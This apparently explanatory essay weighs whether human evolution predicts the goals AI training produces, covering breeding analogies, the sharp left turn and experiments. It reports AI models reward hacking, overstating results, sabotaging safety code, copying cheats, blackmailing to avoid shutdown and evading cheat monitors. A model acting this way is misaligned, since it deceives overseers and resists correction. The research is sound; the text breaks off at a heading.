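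Flattery is also a different kind of failure from the one in human evolution. If an AI learns to flatter because people reward flattery, it has learned what the ratings favoured. The fault is in the ratings, so better ratings would help.

Developers can't easily stage some of the cases that matter most, such as giving an AI real control over a country's power grid to see what it does. They can simulate such a situation, or make it look as though nobody is watching, but a capable AI may recognise the test. Developers' ability to choose training cases therefore weakens the claim that unintended goals are likely, especially for goals that affect the AI's ordinary work. It weakens the claim less for a goal that would change the AI's behaviour only when the AI had enough power to achieve it.

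### Dogs, hens and tigers

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human ratings, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy", mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits, at least across the range of behaviour we see in people now. He adds that if the friendliest and cleverest of them carefully continued the breeding programme, it might break down only far beyond present human abilities.

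Dog breeders, for example, wanted good companions and mostly got them. Over more than ten thousand years with people, dogs have come to differ from wolves in ways that suit us. They release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces, and have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Most modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. We wouldn't call this a failure just because dogs don't try to maximise their fitness.

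Even people who favour comparing AI training to dog breeding admit that a friendly dog would not be a safe ruler. A dog with superhuman intelligence might want owners who played with it more and loved it more than any human does, and it might build such owners and neglect us. Breeders could watch for this and correct it if they raised dogs' intelligence slowly, but no breeder has tried.

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir, gives both sides good arguments about breeding. Simplicia would expect dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty to stay roughly loyal even as they became smarter than us. Doomimir answers with breeding programmes that went wrong. Researchers who selected for small insect populations got insects that ate each other's larvae, rather than insects that bred less, as one might have hoped. Farmers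 who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got bullies, because a hen can lay the most by making her neighbours lay less.

Simplicia replies that such results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought about what the selection rewards. Later work on hens supports her. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages by their combined output, so that a bully no longer gained by harming her neighbours. Within a few generations the hens laid more and killed each other far less often. But this solution depended on somebody first noticing the bullying, which hens can't hide.

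Pessimists also point to tigers. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so a tiger that looks bright orange to us blends into the forest for them. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, and how tigers looked to anyone else had no effect on the hunt. Similarly, training may control only the behaviour that raters can perceive. Breeding has side effects of this kind too. For example, breeding pugs for flat faces also made it hard for them to breathe.

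Another reason to doubt that AIs will turn out as well as dogs is that a breeder starts with an animal whose traits are already familiar, and each generation differs only slightly from the last. Wolves already lived in groups and formed bonds. An AI developer starts instead with a network of random numbers. Simplicia draws the opposite conclusion from this difference, because breeding is too slow to create new abilities from nothing, while training can. Nobody could breed a dog that speaks perfect English, but developers trained language models to write it using billions of examples.

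Training can specify behaviour in much finer detail than breeding can, but developers know much less about the mind behind that behaviour than a breeder knows about a dog. The breeding comparison therefore doesn't show that AIs will have the goals we want, and its failures are further examples of how selection can go wrong. But it does undermine the argument that AIs will almost certainly have unintended goals because humans don't pursue fitness, since the outcome of breeding depends so much on what the breeder measures and how carefully. Christiano's conclusion is milder than the book's, but in the same essay he accepts that powerful AIs have a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, and that training on a reward doesn't generally produce an AI that wants the reward.

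### Knowing about honesty and wanting to be honest

Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection had no such concept to attach a desire to. This can't be the whole reason people don't want fitness, as the earlier exchange about grandchildren showed, but AI training does differ in this respect. In a 2025 review of the book's argument, Joe Carlsmith argues that language models must learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. When developers then reward honest answers, the network already represents honesty. Carlsmith thinks this makes human concepts more likely to structure what AIs want.

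The standard reply is that a mind can understand a value without sharing it. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk, and what a friendly person will say without being friendly. In 2022, Soares made a related point about tests. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he saw no reason to think that a chimp made clever enough to understand fitness would be more likely to give up its appetite than an equally clever squirrel. By the same reasoning, an AI that answers moral questions well has shown only that it knows the answers.

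Carlsmith grants that understanding the criterion isn't enough to make a mind want it. He claims only that having the concept early improves the odds, and the human case doesn't count against that claim. People learned about fitness without starting to want it, but they learned about it in the last century or so, long after their appetites had evolved, and nothing in the brain rewards a person for reasoning correctly about allele frequencies. The human case shows what happens when a mind learns of the criterion late and gets no reward for pursuing it, whereas language models learn the concept before they receive the rewards.

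Pessimists have a better reply than the one about drunkenness. A model trained on enough text to learn the concept of honesty has also learned what people believe to be honest, what sounds honest, and what a tired rater will let pass. These concepts are all available early, and in most training cases they lead to the same answer. Christiano rejects the comparison with natural selection but has a similar worry. If the raters make systematic mistakes in the data, a model that predicts how they behave will score better than one that answers honestly.

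When an AI learns concepts early, one explanation for the human outcome therefore no longer applies, but this doesn't determine which concept the AI will act on. Its goals are less likely to be as remote from its developers' intentions as a taste for sugar is from allele frequencies. A near miss, such as wanting approval instead of wanting to help, is still quite possible.

### One species is one case

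Doomimir says he keeps bringing up human evolution because it is our only example of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence. Soares likewise calls it "the one real example" we have. If they are right, it deserves attention, but one example can't support much confidence about how often such a process gives the same result.

Suppose somebody has no idea how often processes like evolution produce minds whose goals differ from the criterion they were selected on, and treats every frequency between 0% and 100% as equally likely. Their estimate starts at 50%. One mismatch raises it to 67%, but still leaves a one in four chance that the true frequency is below half. Ten independent mismatches in a row would raise it to 92%. The eight billion people alive count as one case, because they all inherited their brains from the same course of evolution. Beetles and turtles pursue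 proxies for fitness too, but they could never have understood fitness, so they are weak evidence about minds that can understand their criterion.

The calculation also assumes that evolution and AI training are samples from the same population, which critics deny. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that evolution faced a harder task. A genome would have to specify, in advance and for any upbringing, a brain that will grow up to want something very abstract. Perhaps no genome of a reasonable size could do that. If so, evolution's failure is weak evidence about training, which doesn't have to work through a genome.

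One could also compare AI training with the way a person learns. Whether this counts as another example of "intelligence being developed" depends on one's position in the dispute over levels, but it would supply billions of cases with varied upbringings. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* thinks this comparison is better and leads to different conclusions. People don't usually end up wanting reward signals in their brains, so their goals don't match the training signal either, but most children who grow up among decent people become fairly decent themselves.

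That isn't entirely reassuring, because the human brain also rewards some cruelty and cheating. Developers can choose an AI's rewards, whereas parents can't change what a child's brain finds rewarding, but the child starts with a human brain and the AI doesn't. The single-case objection doesn't weaken the claim that a mismatch can happen, since one example is enough to show that. It does mean that we can't estimate precisely from evolution how likely a mismatch is, and any claim that one is nearly certain would need other support.

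### Would slightly wrong goals be disastrous?

Human evolution can't support step 6, the claim that a capable AI with slightly wrong goals would destroy most of what people value. Natural selection has no interests, so nobody lost anything when people began to use contraception. The case for step 6 comes from a separate argument, that an AI pursuing almost any goal hard enough would have reasons to take resources and control from us.

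Doomimir supposes that 100 bits of an AI's goals have to be right for people to survive. Each bit halves the share of possible goals that are acceptable, leaving only about one in 10³⁰. If training towards human-like behaviour gets 20 of those bits right, the odds improve a millionfold but are still only about one in 10²⁴. Simplicia doubts that acceptable goals are so rare. She suggests that a lost Shakespeare play reconstructed with some of the lines wrong might keep most of its value.

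The figure of 100 bits is only an assumption, and the calculation treats the remaining bits as independent and random. Training doesn't shape goals that way. If it gets one human value right, it may well get related ones right for the same reason, and a mistake in the ratings could push many values in the same wrong direction.

Carlsmith accepts the pessimists' view of AIs that pursue slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible, and he finds it plausible that AIs built by current methods will have strange motives. But he thinks developers should aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, whatever it might achieve by doing so. That motive concerns the AI's actions and doesn't require it to share our hopes for the distant future. He compares such AIs to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make, especially on images designed to fool them,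 but are still reliable enough to use.

He admits that a strange mind's refusals are harder to predict, and that an AI with some long-term goals may find a harmful plan that its scruples don't cover. He thinks relying on such scruples in AIs cleverer than us is "extremely dangerous". Carlsmith was about to start a job at Anthropic, which builds AI systems, when he published this. Yudkowsky and Soares think that attempts to build an AI of this kind will fail too. They disagree with Carlsmith over whether a refusal to take control would last in a very capable AI, and the history of human appetites has little bearing on that question.

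### Proof or source of hypotheses?

Much of the disagreement about comparing evolution with AI training arises because people use the comparison in two different ways. One is as a proof that AIs won't want what training favours, because humans don't want what selection favoured. The argument works only if natural selection and AI training share whatever caused the human outcome, so every difference between them is a possible objection. If developers succeed in controlling an AI's goals, they will presumably do so by using one of those differences.

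Evolution can suggest hypotheses about AI training, which may share some of its features. Selection acted on what animals did, whatever their reasons. It also built on appetites that already worked, long before any animal could understand fitness, and those appetites lasted after understanding came. To test for the first feature in a network, researchers can separate two cues that always went together in training and see which one the network follows. To test for the second, they can reward a network before it understands the developers' aim, explain the aim later, and see whether its behaviour changes. Because the results come from the networks themselves, differences between genes and parameters can't refute them.

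A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the underlying argument without referring to biology. When somebody adjusts a very large number of parameters until a system scores well, the score doesn't show how the system achieves it, so nobody can safely infer what the system will do in new conditions without further study. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that any method of growing a superintelligence is likely to run into complications, even one with no parallel in biology.

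This version avoids most of the objections to the comparison, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Even if many systems could pass a test, training may be more likely to find some of them than others. In Davis's dialogue, even Doomimir agrees that the shortest program that does a certain kind of arithmetic correctly on all numbers up to some enormous limit would probably be correct beyond it, although countless longer programs would fail there. Gradient descent also tends to find simple solutions, and researchers have found that separate training runs often produce similar networks. This casts doubt on the book's suggestion that the same training might give an AI different preferences each time.

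Simplicity doesn't guarantee the intended goal either, because "say what the rater will approve of" may be simpler than "be honest". Predicting which one training will produce requires knowing what the data reward and which solutions gradient descent tends to find. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* allows that a comparison with evolution might reasonably have affected someone's estimate in 2005, when there was little other evidence. It likens using the comparison now to predicting the casualties of a particular war from the average of all past wars, when detailed reports about that war are available.

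## Does human evolution show that AI abilities will suddenly outrun alignment?

For most of the past few million years, our ancestors' tools changed very slowly. Then, within perhaps the last 50,000 years, or about 2,000 generations, people settled nearly every kind of land, took up farming and built rockets, although their genes had little time to change. Nate Soares predicts that an AI's abilities will at some point make a similar jump across many fields, and that its good behaviour will break down at the same time. He calls this the sharp left turn.

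This is mainly a claim about timing. Even AIs that improved slowly could have goals nobody intended, but developers would have a chance to notice and correct them. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to follow instructions, lets people switch it off and answers moral questions well. Then its abilities start to extend far beyond its training, and it begins to resist being switched off. Soares expects this because an AI can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking and planning from many different tasks, while nothing similar pulls its goals towards those of its developers. He doesn't assume that the AI redesigns itself, since humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

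Human history fits this prediction only partly. Farming multiplied the human population, and lasting falls in birth rates began only in the last 250 years or so. So people's growing abilities helped them reproduce for thousands of years before their old motives stopped serving fitness. That delay is very short on an evolutionary timescale, but a comparable delay in AI might give developers time to act, or might falsely reassure them.

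### Learning that died with the animal

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human abilities took off suddenly, but argues that AI training lacks what caused this. Animals learn throughout their lives, and each generation takes many billions of learning steps. What they learned is lost when they die, because only their genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes those very slightly each time. Brains improved steadily for a long time, but this made little difference while every new brain had to start again from nothing.

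Human culture let children learn what earlier generations had worked out and add to it. Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates per person, while selection updates the genome once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

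The estimate is crude, because it treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, and the share that survives is a guess. But even if only one part in a hundred million survived, culture would still be about 12 times as fast.

On this account, human abilities jumped because humans stopped losing most of what each generation learned. This did not require a sudden improvement in how brains learn, since every animal's brain already learned quickly. Gradient descent offers no similar gain, because a finished network keeps what it learned in training. To copy evolution, an AI developer would have to train millions of small models, delete them all, adjust the training code slightly and start again. Developers instead spend most of their computing power on one large model, because that works better.

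AI developers usually train each new model from scratch, which looks a little like the death of a generation. Pope replies that little is lost, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even reusing their work perfectly would make little difference.

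Pope explains why he thinks evolution is no guide here by imagining a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Once other carmakers know about the landmines, they have nothing to learn from those explosions.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* still allows that AI could improve very quickly in two other ways. AIs could do AI research, with better AIs speeding up the development of even better ones, or they could gather their own training data, perhaps by running biology experiments much faster than people can. Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture. Researchers can also try both with existing systems and look for problems in advance.

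Pope also argues that humans became capable in so many fields because science kept extending what people could learn from. If so, an AI would need a matching extension of its training data to suddenly become more general. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, offer some support for this emphasis on data. They trained language models using different combinations of public text collections and published model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were very small by current standards and the tests fairly easy, so the proportions may differ for the largest models.

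### Do biologists know what changed in humans?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Pope's account of animals is speculative at best. Animals pass on a lot besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, a mother's hormones affect her unborn young, and beavers inherit dams. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it watches another monkey do the same. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in parts of the monkey brain, which suggests that monkeys have plenty of capacity for learning by imitation. If passing on more learning would have been so valuable, it is odd that animals went so long without evolving to do it.

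Several other changes could have set off the jump in human abilities. Cooking with fire reduced the energy people spent on digestion, and language let them copy ideas accurately and coordinate in larger groups. Kulveit also suggests that culture was a second evolutionary process, in which habits and ideas spread between brains and competed much faster than genes could. Such a process might suddenly produce advantages that genetic evolution had not.

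He illustrates the difference with an imagined case in which an ancestor who repeats the right 128 bits, about as much as 16 characters of text, can cast a spell that raises fitness by half. The ancestor's species might long have been able to pass on far more than 128 bits without having found the right ones. Its abilities would then jump as soon as somebody found them, with no new way of passing information between generations.

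A reader replied that the ways animals pass on what they learn are far weaker than speech. A young monkey that imitates its mother learns how to open a nut but not why the method works, so it is less able to improve on it. This reply supports a narrower version of Pope's argument, in which the important change was that learning began to accumulate. But biologists don't agree on what made it accumulate, so it is hard to be sure that AI development has no equivalent.

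Kulveit adds that AIs do lose much of what they learn. If somebody explained something new to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, the model couldn't use that explanation in a new conversation. Thousands of copies of a model might each work out something useful in separate conversations and lose it when those conversations ended. In this respect they resemble the animals in Pope's account. Developers can save notes from conversations or train later models on them, so some of this learning can be passed on, but perhaps only a little. Nobody knows how much an AI's abilities would grow if developers passed on more of it.

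### Is a case still evidence once somebody has explained it?

In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts that Pope may have explained the jump in human abilities but denies that this makes it irrelevant to AI. He argues that past cases nearly always have different causes from new ones, so dismissing them for that reason would rule out most arguments from history. If civilisation had instead developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to maximise their fitness, he adds, that history would be reassuring about AI, so the real one should be at least a little worrying.

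Pope replies that Soares's argument depends on a general feature of optimisation that produces sharp left turns in both evolution and AI training. The human jump is good evidence of such a feature only if the jump would have been unlikely without it. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain anyway, because animals were already learning so quickly and losing what they learned. Evolution and AI training do share some causes of progress, such as the number of learning steps. But this gives reason to expect the existing trend to continue in AI training, and a jump in evolution once culture begins to preserve what people learn.

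A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose somebody starts with a 20% belief that a general cause of sharp left turns exists, and thinks that such a cause would have made the human jump certain:

| Chance of the human jump without a general cause | Belief in a general cause, given the jump |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 32% | 44% |
| 68% | 27% |
| 95% | 21% |

The first row is roughly what Soares's argument requires, and the last is roughly Pope's view. Someone who is 70% sure of Pope's explanation, and thinks that if it is wrong the jump was very unlikely without a general cause, is in the third row. Someone persuaded by Kulveit, and only 30% sure of Pope's explanation, is in the second. So Mowshowitz is right that the human case can still count as evidence, but how much it counts depends mostly on biology that is still unsettled.

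Mowshowitz later agreed that if the human jump was bound to happen, people should argue about the mechanisms directly. He thinks they cite evolution because the mechanisms aren't obvious to most people without an example. He also thinks culture resembles an AI that gathers its own training data more than Pope does, because people also create material to teach their children.

### Abilities and motives

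The sharp left turn combines the claim that AI abilities will suddenly extend to new fields with the claim that alignment won't extend with them. Steven Byrnes treats the two claims separately in his 2025 review of the debate. This is useful because an AI could remain well behaved after improving suddenly, and could also become dangerous while improving gradually.

On abilities, Byrnes emphasises autonomous learning, which means working out new things without a teacher who already knows them. Humans developed science without copying it from a more advanced species, and the program AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. In 2023 Byrnes thought language models couldn't learn this way but future AIs would. If he is right, gaining this ability could cause a large jump in what AIs can do, even without the blocked channel Pope describes.

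Pope replied that an AI can teach itself only where it can tell its good work from its bad. A chess game has a winner, and a computer can check a mathematical proof, but no quick test shows which of two military strategies is better. This suggests that abilities could jump in some fields long before others.

The pessimistic argument about alignment is that experience corrects an AI's mistaken beliefs but not its unwanted motives. If an AI misunderstands physics, its machines won't work, but wanting the wrong thing causes no such failure. Byrnes also gives the opposite argument, that wanting something is easier than bringing it about. A child can want everyone in the world to have enough to eat long before she has any idea how to arrange it. A good motive might therefore cover situations that an AI doesn't yet know how to reach.

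Parents' love for their children survived the growth of culture and still leads parents to care for them. The desire for sex survived too, but contraception lets people satisfy it without reproducing. Whether a motive keeps its original effect seems to depend on what the motive is for and what new abilities make possible, so a jump in ability needn't undo every part of an AI's training at once.

The engineering record up to 2023 was encouraging. Pope compared eight alignment techniques with eleven advances in AI capability and expected no serious conflict between any technique and any advance. For example, he expected training on human ratings to keep working well when developers changed the balance between a model's size and its training data. But human researchers had made those advances, and the models of the time had little power to resist correction. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently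 large increase in ability to break every known alignment technique.

Soares had said in advance that he would not treat good answers to moral questions as evidence against a sharp left turn, because he expected AIs to give such answers before the turn. He admitted this was inconvenient, since sceptics might see no reason to change their minds until it was too late. It also means believers have few chances to find out if they are wrong.

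### Faster progress in 2026

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, of 13 OpenAI models. All were tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

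The change bears on how smoothly AI improves, but a sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean a sevenfold change in what AIs can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, through which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that the test data were limited.

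If the acceleration is real, its cause matters more for this dispute than its size. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. It also had spare computing power. Such a backlog would give a one-off boost. If AIs were doing much of the research, the faster progress could be the start of the feedback loop that Pope described, and might continue to speed up. The loss curve alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

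Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two other measures of ability, both broad indexes, stayed on trend. METR researchers hypothesise that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company may have had a one-time gain from the same kind of training, which would be a sudden change without any AI speeding up its own development.

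*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of whether AIs can improve AI. Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one, published by human researchers, that the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Owen's early answer to the title's question is "No".

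The result is evidence against the idea that AIs could already replace human researchers in late 2026, but it covers only one invention and a few models. AIs can speed up research without inventing new methods, for example by writing code and running experiments for the people who invent them. So the feedback loop could begin before a model passes this test.

Neither the loss figures nor Epoch AI's score measures alignment. To test that half of Soares's prediction, researchers would need to compare a model's behaviour before and after a large jump in ability, including in situations where it could gain by disobeying. The models in Epoch AI's test did overstate their results in their write-ups, which is a relevant problem. Developers who hope to use AIs for alignment research will need a way to check such reports, especially if the research moves faster than people can follow.

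## What do experiments on trained AI systems show about the goals they learn?

If human evolution is a good guide to AI training, researchers should find three things in trained systems. The systems should learn proxies that stop matching the training target once conditions change, as our taste for sugar did. They should not adopt the training target as a goal, just as people don't pursue fitness. And the gap between what a system pursues and what its training rewarded should widen as the system becomes more capable, since people moved furthest from reproduction after inventing reliable contraception.

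A result that fits one of these predictions supports the comparison with evolution only if ordinary accounts of how networks learn don't predict it too. For example, neural networks often rely on whichever feature of their training data is easiest to use, even an unreliable one, but this can be explained without biology.

### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to run through levels full of enemies and obstacles and reach a coin. The coin was worth ten points and was the only source of reward. In every training level it lay at the far right, so running right earned the same reward as looking for the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the enemies skilfully but generally ran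 past the coin to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The network missed the coin less often than a player who couldn't see it would have, so the coin still had some influence.

The same researchers trained other networks in mazes. One learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A third earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the network routinely collected all the keys before it opened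 the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Of these results, this is the most similar to people overeating now that food is plentiful.

Langosco and colleagues made the comparison with evolution themselves. Their experiments support the prediction about proxies, but show only that such failures can happen. The researchers deliberately built the ambiguity into the levels, so the results can't show how often it arises by accident. Whether the network follows colour or shape depends on which features this kind of network learns most easily, and evolution gives no reason to expect it to follow colour.

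The failure was also easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the network became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin even though every rewarded level had it at the right-hand end. That agent had the advantage of continuing to learn, without reward, in levels where the coin had moved.

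These fixes support Pope's argument that developers can add the cases that evolution lacked. But the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate. A developer who hadn't noticed that the coin was always on the right would have had no reason to move it.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Language models can also learn something much broader than their training required. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrow task. They used 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

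In a control experiment, the person asking for the code said it was for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same insecure code but did not become hostile.

The main experiment partly supports the prediction about proxies. The training examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "be an assistant who harms people", and the model learned something close to the second. The control experiment is hard to match with anything in biology, because an allele spreads according to its effects, whatever the reason for the behaviour. A common machine-learning account explains both results. The model has learned from human writing what kind of person secretly sabotages code, and fine-tuning on such code makes it more likely to answer as that kind of person. In the control, a teacher's request for examples explains the insecure code, so the code doesn't suggest a malicious author.

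Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is worse on some questions than on others. They recorded the original models' activations (the numbers inside a network as it processes text) while the models read the test questions. These activations could help predict how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changed the activations in similar ways for the training examples and the test questions. Both findings suggest that the misbehaviour spreads along connections the model had already formed. They explain the pattern better than the comparison with evolution does, though they don't contradict that comparison.

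### When a model learns to cheat

In emergent misalignment experiments, researchers deliberately train a model on bad behaviour. Models can also pick up bad behaviour when developers are trying to teach them something useful. One example is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tests. They gave it documents that described ways of cheating, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests of other misconduct. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of runs, although nothing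 in its training had rewarded sabotage.

After further training on people's ratings of its conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when using software tools to do tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. This reduced its other misconduct by 75–90%, although it cheated as much as before.

The training target rewarded the cheating, so the cheating was not a proxy that diverged from the target. The sabotage is closer to what we would expect from the comparison with natural selection, because it was an unintended trait that came with a rewarded one, like the larger ears in the wolf example. But telling the model that cheating was acceptable reduced the sabotage, while a similar instruction to a wolf about running wouldn't change its ears. This suggests that the sabotage depended on what cheating implied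 about the model's character, as in the example of the computer security class.

Developers can also penalise cheating that a monitor detects during training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, much as selection made tigers hard for deer to see. Their method uses the detected cheats to change only a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented cheats that the monitors had missed. Natural selection has no similar way to collect unwanted traits in one place and delete them.

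Cheating can even spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of each other's work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had also been empty.

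The agents' parameters never changed, so this is closer to culture than to natural selection. Most of these agents rarely cheated on their own, and the experiments show that a model's behaviour when it works alone is a poor guide to its behaviour in a group. They don't show what goals training gave the models.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) may lead to a more general account of how such traits arise. It introduces a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The Price equation does something similar for populations, but this method uses measurements from the training itself. If it works for large models, researchers will rely less on guessing from evolution which traits training favours.

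### How far does good training carry over?

In 2025 Anthropic tested leading AI models in fictional dilemmas and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the main cause in Anthropic's Claude models was a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. When a test gave the model control of email and other tools, it seemed to treat this as the start of a dramatic story and to act as AIs do in science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

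If this is right, the blackmail came from text the model was trained on before it received any rewards. Nobody intended the behaviour, but it isn't a proxy for the reward, so it doesn't support the comparison with evolution.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on three tests of whether the model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

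| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

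The last row is the most surprising, because in those examples a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The result depended on the quality of that advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate was 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

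Training on near-copies of a test had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. *Teaching Claude Why* therefore contains evidence on both sides. The narrow training failed as the comparison predicts, while the advice on dilemmas changed behaviour in conditions very unlike those of the training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards it, and they can't rule out bad behaviour that their tests miss.

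A model's earlier training can affect what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification, a description of how a model should behave. Models trained on different specifications could then end up with different values after identical alignment training. This supports the premise that many goals fit the same training, and it shows that developers can influence which of those goals a model learns. Carlsmith expected a similar effect when he argued that a model's early concepts would structure its goals.

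Researchers at Anthropic disagree, at least in emphasis, about how well alignment training works in general. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report much better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

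Lindsey's statement and the work of Chen and colleagues can both be right. Chen and colleagues chose problems that researchers already knew how to measure, so the agents could keep adjusting their methods until the scores improved, but nobody has a comparable score for good character. Lindsey's statement supports the prediction about proxies, while the work of Chen and colleagues counts against treating such failures as unavoidable. Neither settles how a model would behave in a situation its developers had never thought to test.

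### Do models want the score?

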